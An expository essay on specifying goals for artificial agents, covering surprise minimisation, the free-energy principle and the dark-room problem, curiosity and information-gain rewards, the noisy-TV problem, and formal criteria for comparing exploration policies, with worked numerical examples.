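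If Putnam is right, an agent raised entirely in a simulator has no goal about apricots, however well its model matches the real fruit. Its "apricot" variable refers to whatever data in the simulator produced the images, so an agent that preserves that data is achieving its goal, not deluding itself. If an agent learned from real fruit, its variable does refer to apricots, and when it takes a photograph of an apricot for the fruit, it is mistaken by the standard of its own goal.

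That account of the photograph is attractive, but the agent has been in contact with many things in the causal chain, including the light from the fruit and the signal from the camera. Philosophers of language call this kind of difficulty the qua problem. A person who points at an apricot and names it has also pointed at a fruit, a surface and an orange thing, and contact alone doesn't determine which of them the name refers to. People usually resolve this through a shared interest in the fruit, which a newly built agent lacks.

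## Strategies that aim at predictable experience

A designer can avoid specifying "apricot" by giving the agent a goal that doesn't refer to anything in the world, such as avoiding surprises. The agent's model assigns a probability to each possible percept, and the agent acts to receive probable ones.

Aiming for predictable percepts is different from predicting percepts well or knowing the environment's state. A weather forecaster can predict rain without making the weather any steadier. Someone watching a fair coin knows how it landed each time but can't predict the next toss. A prisoner in a dark cell has very predictable percepts but may know almost nothing about the city outside.

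### Predicting percepts without knowing their cause

The best-known general guarantee about prediction belongs to Ray Solomonoff's method, which AIXI uses for its own predictions. The predictor mixes all computable probability distributions over sequences of percepts. It gives a distribution $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. Call the mixture $\xi$. If each percept is a 0 or a 1 and $\mu$ is the true distribution, then

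$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(1 \mid o_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid o_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. It holds because the mixture contains $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and so gives every sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The expected logarithm of the ratio of $\mu$'s probability to the mixture's is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, however long the sequence. At each step, the squared error is at most half of that step's contribution to the expected logarithm.

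If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the total squared error over all time is at most about 347. The predictor's probabilities are then off by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 steps on average, and after the last of these steps they stay within 0.1 of the true probabilities.

The environment state does not appear in the bound. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses "environment" to mean the distribution that generates the sequence, so two worlds that produce the same percepts with the same probabilities count as one environment. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a good example of what this leaves open. Suppose your watch shows one o'clock. That may be the right time, or it may be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. All three hypotheses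 predict that the watch will show five past one in five minutes. Solomonoff's method favours the first because it is the simplest, which is usually sensible, but the error bound holds just as well if one of the others is true.

The bound also concerns a passive observer. For an agent, the bound can cover the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, but not those that would have followed other actions.

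Solomonoff's scheme is uncomputable, as Hutter notes in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, so a real agent has to approximate it, and an approximation can lose the guarantee on total error. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that are close to Solomonoff's on average over sequences drawn from the mixture. A world of complexity $K$ has a weight of only about $2^{-K}$ in that average, so a predictor can do very badly in that world with almost no effect on its average. An average gap of $\eta$ allows a total error of about $\eta\,2^{K}$ there, up to a constant factor. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $K = 40$, that is around a billion, while Solomonoff's own predictor would have a total error of at most 14.

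### How an observer finds a hidden state

An observer with the right model can sometimes also learn the hidden state. *Synchronizing to the Environment* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) describes a process that moves among three hidden states, A, B and C, and emits a 0 or a 1 at each move. The observer receives only the symbols. In the paper's sample run, the process passes through B, C, B, A, A, C, B and C, and emits 0111010.

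Suppose the moves in that run are the only possible ones. Every 0 then leads to C. A 1 leads from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to A. An observer who knows these rules but not the starting state needs at most two symbols to work out the current state. After a 0 the process must be in C, and after two 1s in a row it must be in A, whichever state it started in. From then on the observer can follow every move.

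Crutchfield and Feldman measure the observer's progress by its average uncertainty about the state $v$ after a string $s^L$ of $L$ symbols:

$$\mathcal{H}(L) = -\sum_{s^L} \Pr(s^L) \sum_v \Pr(v \mid s^L) \log_2 \Pr(v \mid s^L).$$

The observer is synchronised when its uncertainty about the process's current state reaches zero. If the three states are equally likely at the start, this uncertainty begins at 1.58 bits and falls to zero after two symbols. The next symbol can still be uncertain to a synchronised observer. If the process emits 0 and 1 with equal probability in state A, the observer will guess the next symbol from that state correctly only half the time.

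Synchronising requires a correct model. Suppose states A and B of the three-state process emit a 0 with the same probability. Merging them would give a simpler, two-state process that produces every string of symbols with the same probability. An observer with the three-state model will sometimes be certain that the process is in B, while the two-state model has no B. The observers could not tell from any amount of data which model is right.

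The model also affects how random the world appears. In a stream that alternates between 0 and 1 forever, the only uncertainty is which symbol came first, which is one bit. An observer that ignores the pattern and divides the uncertainty of a ten-symbol block by ten gets 0.1 bits per symbol, although nothing after the first symbol is random. Crutchfield and Feldman also prove that an observer that wrongly assumes it is synchronised makes the opposite error and underestimates the randomness.

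A learner can reduce its prediction error while losing track of the state. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) tests a filter, a program that estimates hidden quantities such as position and velocity from scrambled readings. The filter's estimates followed the true values closely when it learned how the hidden quantities change over time. But when it had to learn how those quantities produce the readings, its loss quickly reached a minimum while its estimates moved far from the true values.

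### The free-energy bound

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain's main job is to reduce the error in its predictions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this to action, so that organisms perceive and act in ways that keep surprise low. Surprise here means $-\log_2 p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability the agent's model gives to percept $o$. A percept with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise.

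An agent usually can't calculate this number. As *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* explains, it would have to add up every environment state that could have caused the percept:

$$p(o) = \sum_x p(o, x).$$

That is easy for a plate that either holds an apricot or doesn't. A room described by 100 yes-or-no features has about $10^{30}$ states.

The agent can instead choose an approximate belief $q(x)$ that is simple enough to work with, for example one that treats the features as independent. It then calculates the free energy,

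$$F = \sum_x q(x) \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(o, x)}.$$

Since $p(o,x) = p(o)\,p(x \mid o)$, the same quantity splits into two parts:

$$F = -\log_2 p(o) \;+\; \sum_x q(x) \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x \mid o)}.$$

Free energy is the sum of surprise and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the approximate belief is from the exact one that Bayes' rule would give. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two beliefs are the same. Free energy is therefore always at least as large as surprise, so an agent that lowers its free energy lowers an upper bound on its surprise.

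The apricot agent's model gives even odds to a real apricot and an empty plate, and assumes the camera is right 95 times in 100. A frame showing an apricot has probability 0.5, so its surprise is 1 bit. If the agent keeps its belief at even odds after seeing the frame, the free energy is about 2.2 bits. If it raises its belief in the apricot to 0.95, the free energy falls to exactly 1 bit. Changing its belief can't lower the free energy any further, so the agent then has to act to get more probable percepts.

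The "exact" belief is exact only relative to the model, so the wax apricot would give the same 1 bit.

### The dark room

An agent's percepts are very predictable in a dark, silent room, so an agent that minimises surprise should apparently go into one and stay there, but animals mostly don't. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection to surprise minimisation as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

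Friston replies that the objection uses the wrong quantity. A dark room minimises the entropy of the percepts, which depends only on how often each one occurs. The free-energy principle concerns average surprise under the agent's model,

$$-\sum_o f(o) \log_2 m(o),$$

where $f(o)$ is how often percept $o$ occurs and $m(o)$ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the model gives darkness a probability of 1/1,000 and divides the rest evenly among 16 percepts of a busy street. The street has an average surprise of about 4 bits per step and the dark room about 10, even though the room's entropy is zero. An agent with this model will leave the room. Friston adds that some animals do live in caves, and their models would make darkness unsurprising.

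The reply works, but it requires a lot of the model. If the model contained only how common each percept is, and breakfast were the most common, the agent would minimise its surprise by having breakfast forever. Friston therefore says that the model must include wandering from state to state. The model must also resist revision by evidence. If an agent learned its expectations by Laplace's rule of succession, then after $n$ moments, all of them dark, it would give darkness a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 98 such moments, another would carry only about 0.01 bits of surprise, and the agent would have no reason to leave.

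Thornton objects that the model now explains all of the agent's behaviour. He imagines four robots that film football matches, each of which minimises surprise under a different model. A pink blob appears in the picture. The first robot's model treats pixels as light from solid objects, so the robot moves about to get a sharper edge and crashes into a barrier. The second robot's model treats blobs as ordinary, so it does nothing. The third robot's model treats untextured patches as improbable, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth robot has a roughly human model, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

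Friston answers that only one of these models would have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark points out that this comparison requires specifying the robots' task and the period over which to average. Many different animals live in the same forest, and it isn't clear in what sense one of them is best suited to it.

Thornton's examples seem decisive for anyone designing an agent. All four robots follow the same rule, and everything we would normally call their goals is in their models. A designer can put a goal in the model. If the model gives a 0.9 probability to there being an apricot on the plate, a frame with an apricot has 0.22 bits of surprise and an empty one has 2.84, which gives the agent a reason to get an apricot into the frame. But because surprise depends only on the percept, holding up a photograph of an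 apricot would lower it just as much as fetching the fruit.

### Are expectations just desires?

The dispute revived in 2020, when Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, questioned whether predictive processing could explain motivation at all. They argue that hunger doesn't explain why someone would leave the room, because a person lying in the dark can correctly predict getting hungrier and then dying. Saying that thirsty people predict that they will drink isn't enough either, because they could remove the mismatch by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it may be easier. If they can't revise the prediction, it is hard to explain why people refuse water when they are fasting or think it is unsafe.

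Saying that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave may be an empty explanation. Sun and Firestone compare it with B. F. Skinner's behaviourist explanation of talking to oneself as self-reinforcement. Noam Chomsky replied to Skinner that an explanation like that fits any behaviour.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that agents make optimistic predictions and hold some of them with great confidence. An animal in a famine keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, and it forages to reduce the resulting error. An agent's confidence in a prediction also determines whether it acts to fulfil the prediction or revises it. A hunger striker is temporarily more confident in a social expectation than in one about food. A child who thinks she is brilliant at mathematics may give up that expectation after enough bad results. On this view, a desire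 is a prediction that the agent more readily acts to fulfil than revises.

*Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, a rejoinder by Sun and Firestone, adds a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that every bodily need stays satisfied. Most people would still want to leave. Predictions of seeing friends and going on hikes count as optimistic only because people want these things, so using optimism to explain why they would leave already relies on desire. Pessimistic predictions are harder still to explain. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may bring less cash and ask friends to watch them. If predictions drove action in the proposed way, this one should make them drink more.

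I think the pessimism argument shows that ordinary predictions can't all be goals.

Van de Cruys and colleagues can reply that predictions about one's own actions move the body only when they are held confidently. But then something has to determine which predictions are held confidently, and the obvious candidate is the drinker's desire to stay sober. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* regards the dark-room objection as easy to dismiss. It also rejects the word "optimism", because an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about sitting in them.

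### Adding a reason to look around

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues give Sun and Firestone a different reply, arguing that an agent that wants low surprise over a long period has to learn about its world, so it may accept more surprise now to have less later. Such an agent minimises expected free energy, which includes a term for information gain. Sun and Firestone ask how long the period is supposed to be. They also doubt that better prediction explains why a dying patient finally takes an exciting trip.

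Current versions make the division of labour explicit. In Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, the derivation starts from expected surprise and then replaces the model's probabilities for outcomes with a "preference distribution" that doesn't depend on the action. The designer can build this distribution from any cost function $h(o)$ by making costly outcomes exponentially improbable. The agent then chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

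$$\beta\, I(x; o \mid a) - \mathbb{E}[h(o) \mid a],$$

where $I$ is the information the percept is expected to give about a hidden quantity $x$, and $\beta$ sets how much that information is worth. Here the goal has openly moved into the prior, as the critics said it would.

Curiosity can keep the apricot agent away from the photograph, but only while the agent is uncertain whether fetching the fruit will succeed. Let a frame without an apricot have a cost of 1, and let $x$ be whether there is an apricot on the plate. The photograph has no cost and gives no information, so it scores 0. Fetching the fruit has an expected cost of 0.23 and gives about 0.49 bits of information, because the agent sometimes drops the fruit and the frame helps to show whether it did. Fetching therefore wins if $\beta$ is above about 0.47. If the agent learns never to drop the fruit, the frame gives it no information.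 Fetching then scores $-0.05$, because of the camera's errors, and the photograph wins for every value of $\beta$.

The same researchers prove in *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) that an agent of this kind can learn the truth. It needs a discrete set of hypotheses with finite initial uncertainty $H_0$, a large enough $\beta$ that costs don't outweigh information, and outcomes that distinguish the true hypothesis from the others. The expected probability on false hypotheses falls to $\epsilon$ or below after

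$$T \ge \frac{\bar\beta\, H_0}{A\,\epsilon}$$

steps, where $\bar\beta$ is the largest value of $\beta$ used and $A$ measures how far the hypotheses differ in the costs they predict. With $\bar\beta = 1$, $H_0 = 2$ and $A = 0.1$, 400 steps are enough to bring it down to 5 per cent. If two worlds are observationally equivalent, they predict the same costs, so when they are the only hypotheses $A$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues also bound the agent's regret, but the bound grows at every step by the possible gap between the cost function the agent uses and the true one.

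### Worlds that do not keep still

In some worlds, an agent can't get predictable percepts by doing nothing. Suppose a quantity $x$, such as the tilt of a pole, changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = k x_t + u_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's push and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with variance 1. If $k = 0.9$, the pole tends to right itself, and an agent that does nothing will see the variance of the tilt settle at about 5.3. If $k = 1.1$, every tilt grows, and after 50 steps without a push the variance is over 65,000. An agent that pushes back by exactly $k x_t$ keeps the variance at 1 in both worlds. Under a bell curve fitted to the tilts, doing nothing adds about 1.2 bits of surprise per step in the stable world, but 8 bits and rising in the unstable one. To avoid that, the agent has to sense the tilt and be able to correct it.

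Berseth, Geng and colleagues built learners on this principle in *SMiRL* (2019). The learner alternates between fitting a probability model to what it has encountered and improving its policy so that it encounters things that are more probable under that model. Without any task reward, these learners played Tetris and Doom, kept a simulated humanoid from falling, and escaped enemies in a maze. This can work in Tetris, for example, because clearing rows keeps the board familiar. New pieces keep falling whatever the player does, and they fill a neglected board with unfamiliar arrangements. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart and colleagues extended the approach to partly observed worlds with an agent that keeps a belief about the hidden state.

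These successes depend on the agent having no easier way to get steady percepts. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker used its delusion box for this purpose. Similarly, *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that surprise-minimising agents can settle in a part of their world where nothing random happens and stop looking for new experience. It describes two earlier methods that alternate between minimising and maximising surprise for fixed periods, and argues for choosing between the two according to the situation instead. Rewarding surprise also causes problems, which belong under strategies for gaining information.

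Others have added a reward for low surprise to an ordinary reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did this in a simulation of energy pricing. The surprise term worked best with a weight of about 0.12, and energy use was steadier than with the energy reward alone. Low surprise has a smaller role here than in the work of Berseth and colleagues, but this approach avoids the dark room because the main reward still defines the agent's task.

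### Goals as predictions the agent makes true

A 2026 proposal uses self-fulfilling predictions to define the goals of embedded agents. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, so her model of it needs to include herself. The proposal counts an event as her goal if it is probable in that model only because she will act to bring it about. Tomorrow's sunrise is not a goal, because it is probable whatever she does. But if Emmy is confident that an apricot will be on the plate this evening, and it will be there only if she fetches it, then having it there is her goal.

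An advantage of this definition is that the goal can be an event in the world, as Emmy models it, instead of a percept. The definition also explains how an agent can have goals without storing them separately from its beliefs. But it has to exclude side effects. Emmy can be sure that walking to the shop will wear down her shoes, and this will happen only if she walks, yet worn shoes aren't her goal. The words "act to bring them about" exclude worn shoes only if we already know what she is acting for. Similarly, Sun and Firestone's drinker will probably drink, and this depends on the drinker's own actions, but the drinker is trying to prevent it.

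Emmy can't use predictive accuracy to choose her goal, either. If she predicts that she will fetch an apricot, she fetches one, and if she predicts that she will leave the plate empty, she leaves it empty. Either model of herself is perfectly accurate once she adopts it, so something other than the wish to predict well has to determine which one she adopts.

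## Strategies that aim at gaining information

An agent that avoids surprises has little reason to look for anything new, so designers who want an agent to explore usually reward it for doing so. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) defines the main forms this reward can take. Novelty rewards an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. Surprise, or prediction error, rewards it for outcomes its model gave a low probability. Information gain rewards it according to how much an outcome changes its model.

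Surprise and information gain are easy to confuse, and a coin shows the difference. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent considers the two equally likely. It expects heads with probability 3/4, so the first toss has an average surprise of 0.81 bits. But the toss is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the coin by only 0.31 bits. In general, for an action $a$, a percept $o$ and an unknown world $Q$,

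$$\underbrace{H(o \mid a)}_{\text{expected surprise}} = \underbrace{I(Q; o \mid a)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{\sum_Q b(Q)\, H(o \mid Q, a)}_{\text{noise}},$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. The last term is the surprise that would remain if the agent already knew which world it was in. Here it is 0.5 bits, because there is an even chance that the coin is fair, and a fair coin has one bit of noise.

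Once the agent has seen a tail, it knows that the coin is fair. Further tosses then bring no information gain, but each still has one bit of surprise. A reward for rarity falls between these two measures. One common formula gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for a percept that has occurred $N$ times before. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the reward for the next toss is still 0.14, and the total grows without limit if the agent keeps tossing.

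### The noisy television

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent that gets a reward for failing to predict the pixels in its camera image. The agent could watch leaves move in a breeze forever, because it will never predict them exactly. The example usually has a television showing random images instead of leaves.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents trained on prediction error alone learned to play many Atari games without receiving the score. Another experiment put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, which confirmed that randomness could cause trouble for such agents. According to the study, the environment doesn't have to be truly random, because a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a hidden part of the environment can make something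 just as unpredictable to the agent.

The 2017 paper had tried to keep the leaves out of what the agent predicts. It trains an encoder to work out from two successive images which action the agent took between them. The agent's actions don't affect the leaves, so the encoder doesn't need to represent them, and the agent no longer gets a reward for watching them. But an agent with a remote control does affect what is on the television, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that the method is vulnerable to such televisions.

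In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for improving its predictions. Noise then stops producing reward because the agent never gets better at predicting it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares this reward with one for prediction error in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells show 200 random black or white pixels that change at every visit, and each of the others always shows the same picture. After 35,000 steps, an agent that sought prediction error had an average error of 7.11 on the fixed pictures, about what it would get by guessing one half for every pixel. An agent that sought improvement had an error of 2.94.

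An agent can get better at prediction without learning anything useful. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) analyses exploration rewards by the value of information, meaning how much better an agent can expect to do because of what it learns. Watching random images adds nothing to that value. Learning to predict a long but pointless series of pictures wouldn't add to it either, although an agent that sought improvement in prediction would be rewarded for doing so.

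### A knowledge-seeker that ignores noise

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, which did not use the delusion box, has the same weakness as the agents that watch television. Its utility is higher for less probable histories, and in a noisy world every coin toss makes a history less probable, even if the toss rules out no worlds. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that this agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

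Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the agent by rewarding it for changes in its beliefs about which world it is in. If $b$ is the belief before a percept and $b'$ the belief after it, the reward is

$$\sum_Q b'(Q) \log_2 \frac{b'(Q)}{b(Q)}.$$

If every world the agent considers possible gives a percept the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. Each logarithm is then $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the agent gains nothing from the percept, however improbable it was. Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids inescapable traps, because they would prevent it from learning more.

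*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares this agent with one that seeks entropy. The two have the same objective when all the possible worlds are deterministic, because the noise term, as in the equation for the coin, is then zero. They behave differently in noisy worlds. *Hooked on Noise*, an online demonstration, puts both kinds of agent in a grid with one tile that produces random percepts. The entropy-seekers stay at the tile and don't explore the rest of the grid, while the information-seekers ignore it.

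A strategy of gaining information works only if the agent seeks information about something it can't keep making uncertain again. An agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the present state of the room could toss a fair coin under a cup, lift the cup to gain one bit, and repeat. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by having the agent seek information about which world is the actual one, which stays fixed while the agent explores.

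### Comparing what two explorers could know

An agent can gain information at every step and still have missed a better opportunity at the start. Viteri and colleagues propose a way to compare policies that accounts for this. One policy explores at least as well as a second if someone who has the first policy's history could convincingly imitate the second's, whichever world is actual.

The imitation comes from a decoder $G$, a rule that turns one history into another and may use random numbers. The decoder doesn't know which world produced the history. Let $E(Q)$ be the distribution of the history the agent collects in world $Q$, and $T(Q)$ the distribution it should imitate. The error of the best decoder is

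$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_G \sup_Q d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big((GE)(Q),\, T(Q)\big).$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The formula minimizes the decoder's error in its worst-case world. Policy $\pi$ explores at least as well as $\rho$ if, for every $n$, an agent that follows $\pi$ for long enough can imitate the first $n$ steps of $\rho$ with arbitrarily small error. If this holds but the reverse doesn't, $\pi$ strictly dominates $\rho$.

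Both policies start from the beginning, so the comparison is sensitive to lost opportunities. Orseau and colleagues' guarantee about predicting the results of actions not taken covers only what the agent could still do from the point it has reached.

### The alarm

Viteri and colleagues apply the criterion to a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays off. If it plays, the display stays on and responds to two buttons. The button it presses determines the digit shown, and a fair coin determines the digit's colour. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. The display works the same way in every possible world, so the agent learns nothing by playing with it.

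An agent that has inspected can imitate one that plays. It knows how the display works, so it can generate the digits and colours itself, and it copies the alarm from its own history. The reverse doesn't work reliably, because an agent that has played doesn't know the answer that inspection would have given.

Let $s$ be the probability that a policy inspects. To find its error, pick any time $t$ and compare a world where the alarm never rings with a world where it rings only after $t$. If the agent plays, its history up to $t$ has the same distribution in both worlds. The two histories can therefore differ only when the agent inspects, which happens with probability $s$, so no decoder can make its probability of answering "it will ring" differ by more than $s$ between the worlds. If the decoder's error is at most $e$ in each world, it gives that answer with probability at least $1-e$ in the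 first case where it is true and at most $e$ where it is false. Hence

$$(1-e) - e \le s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e \ge \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

A simple decoder achieves this bound by copying the answer if the agent inspected and tossing a coin otherwise. The coin is wrong half the time, so the error is exactly $(1-s)/2$, however long the agent waits.

The error stays at one half even for a patient agent because the criterion requires a single decoder to work in every world, including those where the alarm rings much later than the agent has waited. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to its ringing at the first tick, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent ticks, it gives a later alarm a probability of only about one in a thousand, so if the prior is right, it will seldom be wrong to conclude that the alarm will never ring. Someone who trusts the prior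 may not care about the worlds with later alarms and may find the criterion too harsh, but it is meant for someone who doesn't want the quality of exploration to depend on the prior.

### What the different rewards make an agent do

Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent that seeks surprise always plays, however much it cares about the future, as long as it discounts later rewards at all. Inspecting and playing both begin with a percept that has two bits of surprise, although only inspecting makes that percept informative. Afterwards, each display step gives one bit of surprise if the display is on and none if it is off.

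The rarity bonus also leads the agent to play if the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more. Over 100 steps, an agent that inspects can collect a total reward of at most about 21, because nearly all its percepts are the same blank. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the second button collects about 30. If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, every policy averages zero, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer one mode to the other.

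Empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry into its own later percepts, has the same effect for a different reason. The agent's buttons control the digit on the display, which gives it one bit of empowerment whenever the display is on and about to respond. The long-run average is $(1-s)/2$ bits per step. The error has the same expression, so the policies with the most empowerment explore worst, because they keep the agent's influence over the display instead of finding out about the alarm.

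Other rewards fail to make an agent seek information, each in its own small example. The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for random actions and random results. In one example, one action reveals an unknown bit and another leads at random to one of two states that reveal nothing. The agent's reward is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so it reads the bit only a third of the time. In a similar example, an agent that tries to spread its time evenly over the states never reads the bit, because moving at random spreads its time more evenly.

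An agent that aims to gain information will inspect, whether it plans over any finite number of steps or discounts the future. But if it adds up all the information it will ever gain, without discounting, inspecting and playing tie at two bits. If it inspects, it gets one bit immediately and the other by listening for the alarm. If it plays, it gets both bits by listening, and on average its uncertainty also shrinks to zero. The two options tie because the undiscounted total doesn't penalize waiting, even though the wait has no upper limit.

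### Four bits at once or three in turn

A reward for changing one's beliefs can also fail if it counts the changes badly. In another example, sixteen possible worlds, each described by four bits, are equally likely. One action reveals all four bits immediately. The other reveals the first three bits one at a time and makes the fourth impossible to learn.

Viteri and colleagues compare four ways to reward a change in belief. One is information gain. The Brier reward adds up the squared changes in the probabilities of the worlds, and the Absolute reward adds up the sizes of those changes. The Hellinger reward takes the square roots of the probabilities first, then adds up the squared changes. Without discounting, the totals are these:

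| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

An agent with the Hellinger or Absolute reward chooses to learn less. Under the Absolute reward, each step that rules out half of the remaining worlds gives a reward of 1, so three such steps total 3. But a single change of belief gives at most 2, however much the agent learns from it. The same agents choose correctly in the alarm example, so testing them only there would have missed the problem.

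The order of learning doesn't affect the total information gain, because the expected reward for each step is the fall in uncertainty during that step, so the total depends only on the uncertainty at the start and end. The same is true of the Brier reward, with a different measure of uncertainty. The Hellinger and Absolute rewards come from the 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues. The example doesn't contradict their guarantee, because nothing the agent can do after choosing the three bits will reveal the fourth.

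Rewarding improvement, which worked in the grid with random pixels, has a related weakness. An agent can measure its improvement by how much an updated model shortens the description of its whole history. Viteri and colleagues imagine two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit about the world, the other produces a random bit, and every later percept repeats whichever bit came first. A compressor without information about which button is which can't distinguish the two kinds of history. They prove that in at least one of the two arrangements, some policy with the highest possible score presses the random button. The result may not hold if the designer gives the compressor that information.

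### Rewards that always favour better exploration

Information gain and the Brier reward are reliable if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and percepts, and the prior gives every world a positive probability. Under these conditions, a policy that strictly dominates another has a strictly higher total reward, even without discounting. The same holds for any reward that adds up to the change in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's belief. Strict convexity means that the function's average over two different beliefs is higher than its value at a mixture of them, so learning which belief is right always raises the function's expected value.

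The number of worlds must be finite in this result because the rewards measure average success under the prior, while the criterion concerns the worst world. If eight worlds are equally likely and the average error is 0.01, the error in any one of them is at most 0.08. In the alarm example, there are infinitely many worlds and their probabilities fall towards zero, so the average error can be tiny while the error in some world is still one half. Viteri and colleagues extend the result to some infinite classes of worlds, but not to the one in the alarm example.

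They also construct a score that works for any class of worlds. It uses an endless list of short experiments $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ that the agent could have run from the start, chosen so that every possible experiment is close to one on the list. If $\ell_j(\pi)$ is the error that remains in imitating $T_j$ after the agent has collected as much as it likes, the score is

$$J_w(\pi) = 1 - \sum_j w_j\, \ell_j(\pi),$$

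where the weights $w_j$ are positive and add up to one. A strictly better explorer has no larger error on any item and a smaller one on at least one, so its score must be higher. The weights matter only when policies are good at different things.

That happens often. In one example with two unknown bits, the agent's first action reveals one bit of its choice, and it learns nothing afterwards. If it reads the first bit with probability $s$, its errors for the two bits are $(1-s)/2$ and $s/2$. At least one of these errors is always 1/4 or more, so complete exploration is impossible. No policy is strictly better than any other here, so choosing one requires deciding which bit matters more.

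The score can also be impossible to compute. An agent could run a computer program internally and wait, taking the action that reveals an unknown bit only if the program stops. It would then explore completely if the program stops and learn nothing otherwise. An algorithm that could calculate the score of every such policy to any desired accuracy would therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved to be impossible. The proof doesn't rule out algorithms that handle narrower sets of policies.

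To test a finite version of the score, Viteri and colleagues calculated the best three-step policies for 22 small classes of four or eight worlds. They then measured each policy's largest error in imitating any of 32,768 four-step experiments. Policies that minimised the average error over all three-step experiments did better on this test than Brier policies in 18 classes, worse in 2 and equally well in 2.

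This is modest evidence for the new score, because the researchers designed the comparison after looking at the cases, and in an earlier benchmark with ten classes, a related score never beat the Brier reward and lost to it five times. They also compared the average-error policies with others that minimised the largest three-step error while earning at least the same Brier reward. These other policies won in 15 classes and lost in 6. In 21 of those 22 pairs, neither policy could exactly imitate the other, so a win on this test doesn't mean the winner had learned everything the loser had.

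These results all concern policies that maximise their reward exactly, when the planner already knows which rules the world might follow. They show what an agent has reason to do, but a learning algorithm may do something else. It may also restart many times during training, so it could learn the answer about the alarm on one run even if its final policy always plays.

### Information that is somewhere else

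An agent with a body has to move to where it can get information. In *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, Little and Sommer (2011) study this with agents that learn where each action leads from each state. The agent always knows its current state, but it can try only the actions available there. Little and Sommer measure its ignorance by missing information. For each pair of state and action, they take how far the agent's estimated probabilities of where it will end up are from the true ones, then add these differences together.

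The agent can't calculate its missing information because it doesn't know the true probabilities. But it can calculate how much it expects the next observation to reduce that missing information, which Little and Sommer call the predicted information gain. Suppose an action could lead to any of ten states, and the agent's prior treats all sets of probabilities as equally likely. The predicted gain from the first try is about 0.044 bits. After 90 tries that have led to each state nine times, the predicted gain from the next try is only about 0.0006 bits. The outcome is still as unpredictable as before, so an agent that sought surprise would have no reason to stop trying the action.

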